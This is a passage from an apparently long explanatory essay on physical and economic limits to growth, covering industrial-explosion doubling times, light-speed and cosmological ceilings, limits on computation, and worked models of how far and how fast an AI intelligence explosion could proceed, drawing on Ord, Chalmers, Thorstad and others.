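The table's allowance for costlier mining and energy therefore looks too small for an economy without fossil fuels. It lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, but Binder's separate calculation gives 0.45 with solar power and batteries, and 0.50 with nuclear power. At those rates, the economy would double in about a year and a half, before counting any construction delays. Binder says in his later article that doubling would take closer to two years than one if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

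### Construction delays

A factory that takes two years to build produces nothing in the meantime, and this costs more when the rest of the economy is doubling every year. Binder uses a simple equation to show the effect. Suppose that machines produce k times their own value in new machines each year, but each new machine starts work only after a delay of D years. The growth rate g then satisfies

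g = k e^(−gD)

With a delay of six months and k = 0.8, the economy doubles every 14 months. If k rises to 8, it doubles every three and a half months. If k rises to 80, doubling still takes almost seven weeks, compared with about three days without the delay. A fixed construction delay would therefore prevent the singularity in Davidson and Hadshar's learning curve, as a fixed delay does in Li and colleagues' model of software.

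The delay could shrink. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, whereas most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months. Some steps would still take time, because concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure.

A reader of the series proposed making everything smaller, because many industrial processes speed up in proportion as their equipment shrinks. The reader roughly calculated that machines a fifth of the normal size would give a doubling time of about five weeks. Tiny factories would first multiply and then build full-sized ones. But the reader acknowledged that some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, doesn't scale this way, and nobody has shown that a whole economy could work at that size.

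### Would governments allow it?

Binder's growth rates are little help in predicting how regulation would affect an industrial explosion, because the calculation in the third part of the series assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays. The doubling times of four to eight months are estimates of how fast factories could grow without permit delays.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots but argues that stopping them everywhere would be very difficult. An automated economy could operate almost anywhere, and a country that allowed one would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Competition would also push countries to reinvest most of their output instead of consuming it. If two equal economies could both grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice the size of the second after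 two years.

This is a political argument that input-output tables can't settle. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series, and the person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder has a stronger reply to the claim that a few human jobs would hold back all production. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes the workers could learn the remaining task. Moving them also only postpones the bottleneck, because 20-fold growth is just over four doublings.

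## What do the speed of light and finite matter allow beyond the Sun?

An economy that doubled its energy use every year would need the Sun's whole output after about 44 years. A year later it would need a second Sun, and the nearest Sun-like star is more than four light years away. Growth in its use of energy and matter would then depend on how quickly it could reach other stars, and nothing travels faster than light.

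### Resources grow at most as the cube of time

Imagine a civilisation that spreads out from the Sun in every direction at the speed of light, c, and uses everything it reaches.

1. After a time t, it has reached everything within a distance ct. That is a sphere with a volume of (4/3)π(ct)³.
2. If every unit of volume holds the same amount of matter and energy, the civilisation's resources R are proportional to t³.
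3. R then rises at a speed proportional to 3t², so its growth rate, (dR/dt)/R, is 3/t.
4. R doubles when t becomes 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as large, so the next doubling takes 0.26t.

| Time since the expansion began | Growth rate per year | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 3% | 26 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 1 million years | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

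After a century, the growth rate falls permanently below 3 per cent a year. A civilisation that left some of its stars unused at first could keep growing at 3 per cent for longer. There are roughly four stars per thousand cubic light years near the Sun. If each were as bright as the Sun, an economy that started with the Sun's full output and grew at 3 per cent a year would need every star within reach after just under 500 years. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes t³, so the speed of light prevents it from continuing indefinitely, just as it prevents singular growth.

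As a power law, this is dR/dt = kR^(2/3), with a growth exponent of 2/3. New resources come in only at the surface of the sphere, which grows more slowly than the volume. Shorter rounds of improvement can't raise that exponent. If the civilisation had to bring everything back to the Sun, it could reach only half as far in the same time and use an eighth of the resources, but the growth rate would still be 3/t.

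In Murphy's example, energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year and would exceed this limit soon after it passes the Sun's output. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), it would match the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way about 1,150 years later. In that time, light would cross little more than 1 per cent of the galaxy's width of 100,000 light years.

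Matter is spread unevenly, so growth is usually slower than the formula predicts. The Milky Way is a disc about 1,000 light years thick near the Sun. Once the sphere is wider than that, the civilisation finds new stars only around the edge, and its resources grow roughly as t². After it has filled the galaxy, it has to cross about 2.5 million light years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Reaching a dense cluster of galaxies could briefly make growth faster than t³. But the mass inside a sphere can't exceed the sphere's volume multiplied by the highest density of matter anywhere, and that limit also grows as t³.

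### How much of the universe is within reach?

Over billions of years, the expansion of space turns cubic growth into an S-curve with a ceiling. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how far light that leaves the Earth now could ever travel. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Draw a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, and let a(t) be the factor by which space has stretched since today. Light crosses the map at a speed of c/a(t), which keeps falling. If a(t) = e^(Ht), the total distance it covers is

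∫ c e^(−Ht) dt, taken from 0 to infinity = c/H

A doubling every 12 billion years gives an expansion rate H of 0.693/12 ≈ 0.058 per billion years, so the farthest light can travel on the map is c/H, or 17.3 billion light years. Ord's full calculation, which accounts for the expansion not yet being purely exponential, gives 16.5 billion light years. This limit is the reverse of a finite-time singularity, because light covers only a finite distance on the map in an infinite time.

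That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. *A Map of the Universe* puts the boundary at nearly the same place and estimates that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. A civilisation travelling at light speed could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, anyone still in our Local Group (the Milky Way and its 54 companions) could never leave it.

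Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of those still reachable. Ord points out that a year's wait would make up for this loss if it made the spacecraft faster by the same proportion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

Speed matters far more. A spacecraft that maintains a fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light, so it can reach f³ times as much matter. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth as much. But the expansion of space slows anything that coasts, so maintaining speed requires repeated acceleration. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how far probes would get without repeated acceleration.

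| Launch speed, compared with light | Reach if the speed is constant | Reach if the probe coasts | Bright galaxies a coasting probe could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 billion light years | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | 13.2 billion light years | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
| 99% | 16.3 billion light years | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

Armstrong and Sandberg propose aiming probes directly at every reachable galaxy instead of hopping from star to star. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival. Solar collectors made from the planet Mercury would power the launch. In their model, each batch of collectors takes five years to build and then powers the mining of more of the planet, which is gone after 31 years. Launching fusion-powered probes at 80 per cent of light speed would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

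Nobody has built such a machine, and 30 grams may be far too little. With 500-tonne machines, a size based on a conservative design from 1980, the launch would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 11,400 years. Even 11,400 years is short compared with journeys of billions of years, so travel time would limit growth much more than launch energy would.

If spreading between galaxies is this easy, others could have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a simpler model by the astronomer David Kipping, who found their approach too complicated. His model depends on how often galaxies start sending out probes, how fast the probes spread and when the first ones appear. The absence of visitors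 might mean that civilisations are very rare, that few want to expand or that intergalactic travel is harder than it looks. Ord notes that if others exist, their expanding spheres would eventually meet ours, leaving each civilisation a smaller share.

The ceiling also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) warns that its whole timeline assumes the standard cosmology. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model w is −1, and Ord reported in 2021 that the best estimates were within about 10 per cent of that.

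- **If w is above −1/3,** light could eventually pass any number of galaxies. But growth would still be slow. If matter alone controlled the expansion, for example, the number of galaxies within reach would in the long run rise only in proportion to t.
- **If w is below −1,** distances would reach infinity on a definite date. This "Big Rip" would be a true finite-time singularity in the size of space, but it would tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms beforehand.

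### How much computing could anyone ever do?

A finite supply of energy also limits computing. The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimated how much information a single place could process over the whole future of an accelerating universe:

1. Self-copying machines spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Beyond half the maximum distance the beam would never arrive, so only an eighth of the volume is usable.
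2. Expansion stretches the light on its way back, which leaves about an eighth of its energy on average. Together, these losses leave 1/64 of the original supply.
3. The energy that arrives is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.
4. The boundary of the reachable universe gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, so a computer can't get colder than that without using energy. At that temperature, Landauer's limit is about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules per bit.
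5. Dividing the energy by the cost per bit gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Computers left where the matter is would avoid the losses in step 2, but they would have only a limited time to send back their results. Krauss and Starkman find that they would process about a sixth as much. Computers that never had to send back results could do better, but by at most a factor of 64 if they had the same minimum temperature.

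Much of this total depends on waiting for space to cool. At the present temperature of space, 2.7 kelvin, the same energy would be enough to erase only about 10^90 bits. Ord estimates that space will take around 1.4 trillion years to reach its minimum temperature. A computer would then have to run extremely slowly to stay that cold, and it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures. He also notes that other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. The figure of 10^120 bits is therefore a limit on the total for all time, and is a poor guide to how much anyone could compute in a given year.

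Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't last more than 600 years. Going from one bit to 1.35 × 10^120 takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at 18 months each. This estimate is very generous, because no one could collect energy from more than 600 light years away in that time, so the cubic limit would stop the doublings much earlier.

Reversible computers could avoid the limit because they don't have to spend energy erasing information. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman conceded that finite energy could in theory support infinitely many computations, under certain assumptions about how machines lose heat. But they doubted that this would help thinking beings. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), they argued that consciousness and other sophisticated processing would need to erase information. The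 physicist Freeman Dyson replied that analogue computers could still make endless life possible. A finite digital machine, however, has finitely many states, so it would eventually repeat itself if it ran for ever without outside input.

### Could value grow without more matter?

The economy can grow without using more matter, because people pay for better software, music and medicine, which need not contain more atoms than worse versions. The usual reply is that steady growth would eventually require too much economic value from each atom. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The Milky Way probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Even travelling at the speed of light, nobody could have reached most of those atoms by then.

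Hanson, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, writes that if the economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, each atom within a million light years would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

The date changes surprisingly little if we count bits instead of atoms, to meet the objection that valuable things are patterns of information. By the Bekenstein bound, a sphere with the Earth's mass and size can hold at most about 10^75 bits, or 10^25 per atom. If today's entire economy needed only one bit, and the information it needed grew in proportion to output, growth of 2 per cent a year would bring it to the bound in about 8,700 years.

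The assumption that value grows in proportion to information is harder to defend. N bits have 2^N possible arrangements. If each extra bit could double the value of the best arrangement, a civilisation whose storage grew as t³ could produce value that grew as 2^(t³), faster than any exponential. There is no evidence that value works this way, but the cubic limit on matter doesn't rule it out.

Ord made a similar point in reply to Hanson in 2009. He accepted that a region of space probably has only finitely many distinguishable states, though he noted that this was a conjecture. If each state has a finite value, there is a maximum, as there is for programs on a laptop. But we can't infer from this how large the maximum is or how quickly it rises as the region grows. He added that some arrangements might have infinite value.

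Unless such arrangements exist, the argument rules out a finite-time singularity in value, because a civilisation controls only a finite region at any time. Growth in value at 2 per cent a year for thousands of years looks very unlikely, because someone would have to keep finding arrangements that were better by the same proportion, but counting atoms doesn't prove it impossible. The cubic limit applies directly to physical quantities such as the number of chips.

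### The Busy Beaver bound

Physics may limit growth even in quantities that don't depend on the amount of matter. Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, conjectures that no directly measurable quantity can grow faster than the Busy Beaver function.

The function comes from the theory of Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with n states follows a fixed table of rules for each state. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with two symbols takes before halting, starting from a blank tape and excluding machines that run for ever.

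| n | n³ | BB(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 |
| 4 | 64 | 107 |
| 5 | 125 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 216 | more than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below |

No program can calculate BB(n) for every n. If one could, it could also determine whether any given n-state machine halts, by running the machine for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt. But Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this "halting problem" for all machines. Nor can a program calculate any function that grows faster than BB, because its values would also serve as time limits. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) shows that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the value of BB(7,910).

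To apply this to physics, Ord assumes that no physical machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can't. Most computer scientists and physicists accept this assumption, known as the physical Church–Turing thesis, but nobody has proved it. If some measurable quantity grew faster than BB, someone could measure it at time n, use the reading as a time limit and solve the halting problem. The thesis therefore implies that no such quantity can exist.

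The bound covers cases that the cubic limit misses. Ord's example is a device that switches between two states, waiting longer before each switch. The waits could grow very quickly without the device using more matter or exceeding the speed of light. But if they grew faster than BB, the device could solve the halting problem.

For matter and energy, the Busy Beaver bound is useless in practice. It uses only a limit on what machines can calculate, so it allows exponential growth, double exponential growth and much faster growth, all of which a computer can calculate. The cubic limit is much tighter because it uses specific facts about the universe, namely that space has three dimensions, matter has a limited density and nothing travels faster than light.

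It doesn't even forbid finite-time singularities. Ord gives a separate set of limits for quantities that reach infinity at a definite time, and an ordinary hyperbola satisfies them easily. He also concedes that if the part of the universe we can affect has only finitely many possible states, no measurable quantity could grow forever, even linearly.

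## If infinity is ruled out, how much of the intelligence explosion argument survives?

Most of the argument survives, because an intelligence explosion only requires years of AI progress to happen in months or less, which is possible with finite growth. Physical limits would prevent an explosion only if the ceiling on AI capability were very low or if every doubling had to take months. The assumption that research will keep speeding up for long enough is more open to doubt.

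### What physics would have to show

An intelligence explosion isn't ruled out just because models of AI improving AI predict infinity and nothing physical can become infinite. The same reasoning would imply that bacteria can't multiply, since exponential growth also eventually passes every finite size.

If a growth curve ends in an impossible infinity, growth must depart from it at some point, but we can't infer when from the impossibility alone. World population left its hyperbola more than thirty years before the predicted singularity and long before it ran out of room, which gives some support to the view that we shouldn't trust even the middle of such a curve. But population had roughly followed the same hyperbola through a sevenfold rise since 1500.

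With ε = 0.39, the value from Chan and colleagues' averages, progress becomes ten times as fast once software has improved about 370-fold. A ceiling on software improvement would have to be below that level to keep the speed-up under tenfold, but even the low end of the estimates for the ceiling, five orders of magnitude, is far higher.

### A climb of twelve orders of magnitude

Suppose software improves by 12 orders of magnitude, the midpoint of Forethought's rough estimate, and then stops improving. Its doubling time starts at 4.5 months. A trillionfold gain is log₂(10^12) ≈ 39.9 doublings, so if the doubling time stayed constant, the gain would take 39.9 × 4.5 ≈ 179 months, or about 15 years.

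On the hyperbola with ε = 0.39, it takes less than a tenth of that:

1. The singularity would come after 4.5/(0.39 × ln 2) ≈ 16.65 months.
2. The time remaining is proportional to A^(−ε). When A reaches 10^12, it has shrunk to 10^(−4.68) of the original, or about 1/48,000.
3. 16.65 months divided by 48,000 is about 15 minutes.

Software therefore reaches the ceiling 15 minutes before the singularity. By then it would be doubling about every four minutes, which is hard to believe when a training run can take three months.

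Now add a minimum doubling time of m months. This is the same as a minimum generation time if no round of improvement can do more than double software quality. (If one round could bring several doublings, the limit would be weaker.) Growth follows the hyperbola until the doubling time has fallen to m, and is exponential from then on. The time needed for N doublings is

T = 16.65 × (1 − m/4.5) + m × (N − log₂(4.5/m)/0.39)

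The first term is the time spent in hyperbolic growth, and the second is the time for the remaining doublings. If m is one month, hyperbolic growth lasts 12.9 months and covers 5.6 doublings. The other 34.3 doublings take a month each, so the total is 47.2 months, or about four years. If m is one day, hyperbolic growth lasts 16.5 months and covers 18.2 doublings, and the other 21.7 take about three weeks in total.

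The table gives the time in months for three possible ceilings. The last column is for the ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude.

| Minimum doubling time | Ceiling of 6 orders | Ceiling of 12 orders | Ceiling of 18 orders | Fastest pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months (steady exponential) | 90 | 179 | 269 | 1 |
| None | 16.57 | 16.65 | 16.65 | 48,000 times |
| 1 day | 16.6 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 137 times |
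| 1 week | 17.8 | 22.4 | 27.0 | 20 times |
| 1 month | 27.3 | 47.2 | 67.2 | 4.5 times |
| 3 months | 61 | 121 | 180 | 1.5 times |

In this model, the minimum doubling time affects timing more than the ceiling does. Without a minimum, raising the ceiling from 6 orders of magnitude to 18 delays the end of growth by just over two days. With a minimum of one day, the delay is 40 days. Lengthening the minimum from a day to a month makes 12 orders of magnitude of growth take two and a half years longer. The ceiling mainly determines how good the software is when growth stops, but it also affects timing when the minimum is long. With a minimum of one month, each extra order of magnitude takes another 3.3 months.

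The minimum step length also determines whether the acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion. At 137 times the starting pace, a year's progress takes less than three days. At 4.5 times it takes 2.7 months, which is borderline, and at 1.5 times it takes eight months, which is not an explosion in any useful sense. Physics alone allows steps far shorter than a second, so a minimum of months would have to come from the way developers train and test models.

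### If the ceiling slows growth from far away

The table assumes that the ceiling has no effect until software reaches it. Chan and colleagues expect the returns to research effort to fall as software approaches its limits, and this could start early. Suppose that ε falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude gained, from 0.39 at the start to zero after 6 orders and −0.39 after 12. Progress then speeds up to about 15 times its starting pace at the halfway point before slowing down. With no minimum doubling time, gaining all 12 orders takes about 42 months.

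A ceiling of this kind delays the end almost as much as a one-month floor does. The ranking of floor above ceiling therefore holds only for ceilings that act late, and nobody knows which shape is closer to the truth.

The starting pace is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, so efficiency doubles every 4.6 to 7.6 months. Starting from a doubling time of 7.6 months, the hyperbola with no minimum would take 28 months instead of 16.65.

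### How far does AI need to climb?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a form that doesn't need infinity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His argument has three steps:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
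3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each step holds only if no war, decision not to go ahead, or other obstacle stops people or machines from using their abilities.

The third step depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system can design a proportionately more intelligent successor. He doesn't think this has to hold all the way to infinity. If superintelligence required a hundredfold gain in some ability and each generation improved on the last by 10 per cent, 49 generations would be enough. At a constant three months per generation, that would take about 12 years, which would fit Chalmers's timetable but wouldn't compress years of progress into months. His conclusion about how far AI will rise is therefore easier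 to defend than a claim that the rise will be explosive.

Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy alone, rule out endless improvement. But he argues that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so machines could still become far faster and more intelligent than we are. He also thinks the energy we can foresee using would probably last many generations of AI.

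He takes diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. This ceiling would stop an explosion almost at once, and it doesn't depend on limits to energy or matter.

Chalmers suspects that returns are better than this, because small differences in ability can have large effects. He compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing like it. But one exceptional person is weak evidence about average returns. The estimates of r are a better guide, even with their wide ranges.

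Growth in one ability also might not improve the others. Chalmers points out that an explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it did little for science, war or peacemaking. The worked example has this weakness, because it measures how efficiently software runs. Ord calls such models "labour explosions", since they describe more and more AI researchers of the same quality. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use that labour to make AI more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much the extra effective compute would increase capability. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only a fixed amount of capability, exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in capability.

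Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or AI systems will choose not to build more intelligent successors, or will stop others from doing so. Hyperbolic population growth ended in a similar way, when people chose to have fewer children. But competition could make such restraint harder to maintain. When Chalmers discussed the risks with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government probably wouldn't block such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

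### Would anyone notice?

The blog post *Hutter on Singularity* quotes computer scientist Marcus Hutter's distinction between two kinds of explosion. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency.

Limits on software and on the energy needed for computing would end an inward explosion. An outward explosion would depend on how fast factories can multiply and, much later, on the speed of light. The increase of 12 orders of magnitude is entirely inward, because it uses the same chips throughout.

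Hutter expects that events in an inward explosion would soon be too fast for outsiders to understand, and that conversation with those inside would become impossible. In an outward explosion, outsiders would soon compete with the machines for resources. An outward explosion would therefore be hard to miss, whereas the early part of an inward one could happen inside an existing data centre with little visible change.

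Solomonoff's example shows how different an inward explosion could look to the AI researchers taking part. Each doubling of computing speed takes them two years of their own thinking time, so they see ordinary exponential growth. If physics stops progress after 20 doublings, they have done 40 years of work by their own clocks, while almost four years have passed outside.

By then the researchers would be thinking about a million times as fast as at the start, and one second outside would seem like 12 days. If they asked a person a question that took ten seconds to answer, they would experience the wait as four months. A chemical reaction that took a day would seem to last almost 2,900 years. A minimum generation time that looks short from outside could therefore take up nearly all of the researchers' time.

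Chalmers separates this "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and notes that either could happen without the other. For example, machines might keep getting faster without becoming more intelligent. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### How long must the acceleration last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, the singularity hypothesis has three parts: AI systems learn to raise their own general intelligence, this intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and the result is a break in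 human history.

Thorstad thinks the case for the middle part is weak. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the published version, which is a milder criticism and easier to defend. A model in which an explosion occurs doesn't answer this criticism, because Thorstad can accept that an explosion is possible and still ask for evidence that real research would behave like the model.

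Even a short period of acceleration can save many years. Suppose that progress in the worked example follows the hyperbola until it is ten times as fast as at the start, then stays at that pace. The acceleration lasts 15 months and covers 8.5 doublings. Most of the growth comes after that, and software improves by 12 orders of magnitude in about 29 months, compared with 15 years at the starting pace.

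But r still has to stay above 1 while software improves 370-fold, and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show that it would. If r were 0.9 throughout, with β still at 1.01, the same improvement would take 82 years. Whether r is a little above or a little below 1 affects the date more than any physical limit discussed so far. Thorstad is right on this point, although his argument supports uncertainty about an explosion more than confidence that there won't be one.

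Thorstad also answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that an AI system could become much more intelligent by quickly absorbing far more information. Thorstad finds the gain plausible but doubts that it would suddenly produce superintelligence, since humanity as a whole already has this information and has made only limited progress with it. The comparison is less fair because people can't pool what they know as easily as a single system can.

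*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the critics, agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. But it argues that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, could still change the capabilities of models like today's quickly enough to matter for safety. This is a much weaker claim than one of growth by many orders of magnitude, and it needs much weaker evidence. In the worked example, a thousandfold gain takes 15.5 months on the hyperbola, less than two months longer with a one-month minimum, and 45 months at a steady pace.

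Even if Thorstad is right about acceleration, AI could still become dangerous. Developers might reach the same capabilities through ordinary research, only later and with more warning.

### How near are the ceilings?

Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that growth must slow almost to a stop relatively soon. One of its examples is Lloyd's calculation that computers doubling in power every two years would reach the limits of his one-kilogram machine in about 250 years.

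This ceiling is near in time only on the scale of history, and it is 40 orders of magnitude, or 133 doublings, above the computers of Lloyd's day. At one doubling a month, reaching it would take 11 years, and at one a day, about four and a half months. Nobody could build Lloyd's machine, so growth would stop well before that. Faster growth reaches any given ceiling sooner, so a ceiling can be near in time because growth is explosive, and its nearness is not by itself evidence against explosive growth.

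If Hanson is right that the economy could enter an era in which it doubles every couple of weeks, Vinding expects it to reach its limits within a century or two. His argument rules out rapid growth that lasts for thousands of years, but not a climb that takes 17 months or four years.

Vinding argues separately that growth may already have peaked. World output was growing by about 6 per cent a year in 1965. It has since doubled three times, and the growth rate has fallen to roughly 3 per cent, whereas in earlier history the rate had normally risen over three doublings. In 2017 Vinding considered it overconfident to put the chance of ever seeing faster growth above 90 per cent. In a 2022 update, he describes the evidence as tentative and accepts that the decline could be temporary.

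This conclusion is modest, since one can accept it and still think faster growth is likely. It also concerns the economy as a whole, and AI research is a small part of that, so research could speed up a great deal before the growth of world output changed much.

An explosion could stop far below Lloyd's limit. Ord notes that discussions sometimes assume AI will keep improving until it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. It might stall earlier because neural networks are a poor design, because the training data lack information nobody has written down, or because of some weakness in the system that started the process. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.

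Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, expect friction to bend the curve into an S, but they say nobody knows when it will set in. Every row of the table, from a 17-month climb to a 15-year one, is compatible with growth that eventually levels off, so expecting an S-curve leaves open how high and how steep it will be. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking the sources of friction and how much of AI research is automated, which could improve forecasts with little effort.

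### Fast growth without acceleration

Even steady exponential growth would change a great deal. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends: hardware becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make effective compute grow about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute would rise by ten orders of magnitude in a decade without any feedback loop.

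They also estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if spending stopped growing and the most capable systems stopped improving. At that rate, a project that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Work that only the richest companies can afford now would become available to almost anyone. These figures assume that recent trends in hardware and efficiency continue throughout, which is a strong assumption for anything growing this fast.

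Ord makes a similar point about AI that speeds up research by a constant factor. If progress became ten times as fast and stayed at that pace, its growth would have the same shape as before, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He thinks this alone would create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. In the worked example, software improving at ten times the starting pace from the first day gains 12 orders of magnitude in 18 months, compared with 17 months for the hyperbola with a one-day minimum.

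A tenfold speedup in AI progress would be dangerous partly because other things wouldn't speed up with it. A law that takes two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of AI progress at the old pace. Ord expects AI capabilities to pull ahead of safety research and of society's ability to respond, and larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm that weaker models do. A developer three months behind its rival would also trail by 30 months of progress at the old pace, which could let the leader win outright.

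One response Ord lists is a limit on how much capability may increase each month. A rule that let software double at most once a month would have the same effect as a technical minimum of one month. If developers obeyed it, the climb in the worked example would take about four years instead of 17 months. Regulators would need a reliable measure of progress to enforce it, but Ord describes the available measurements of AI capability as rough and noisy.
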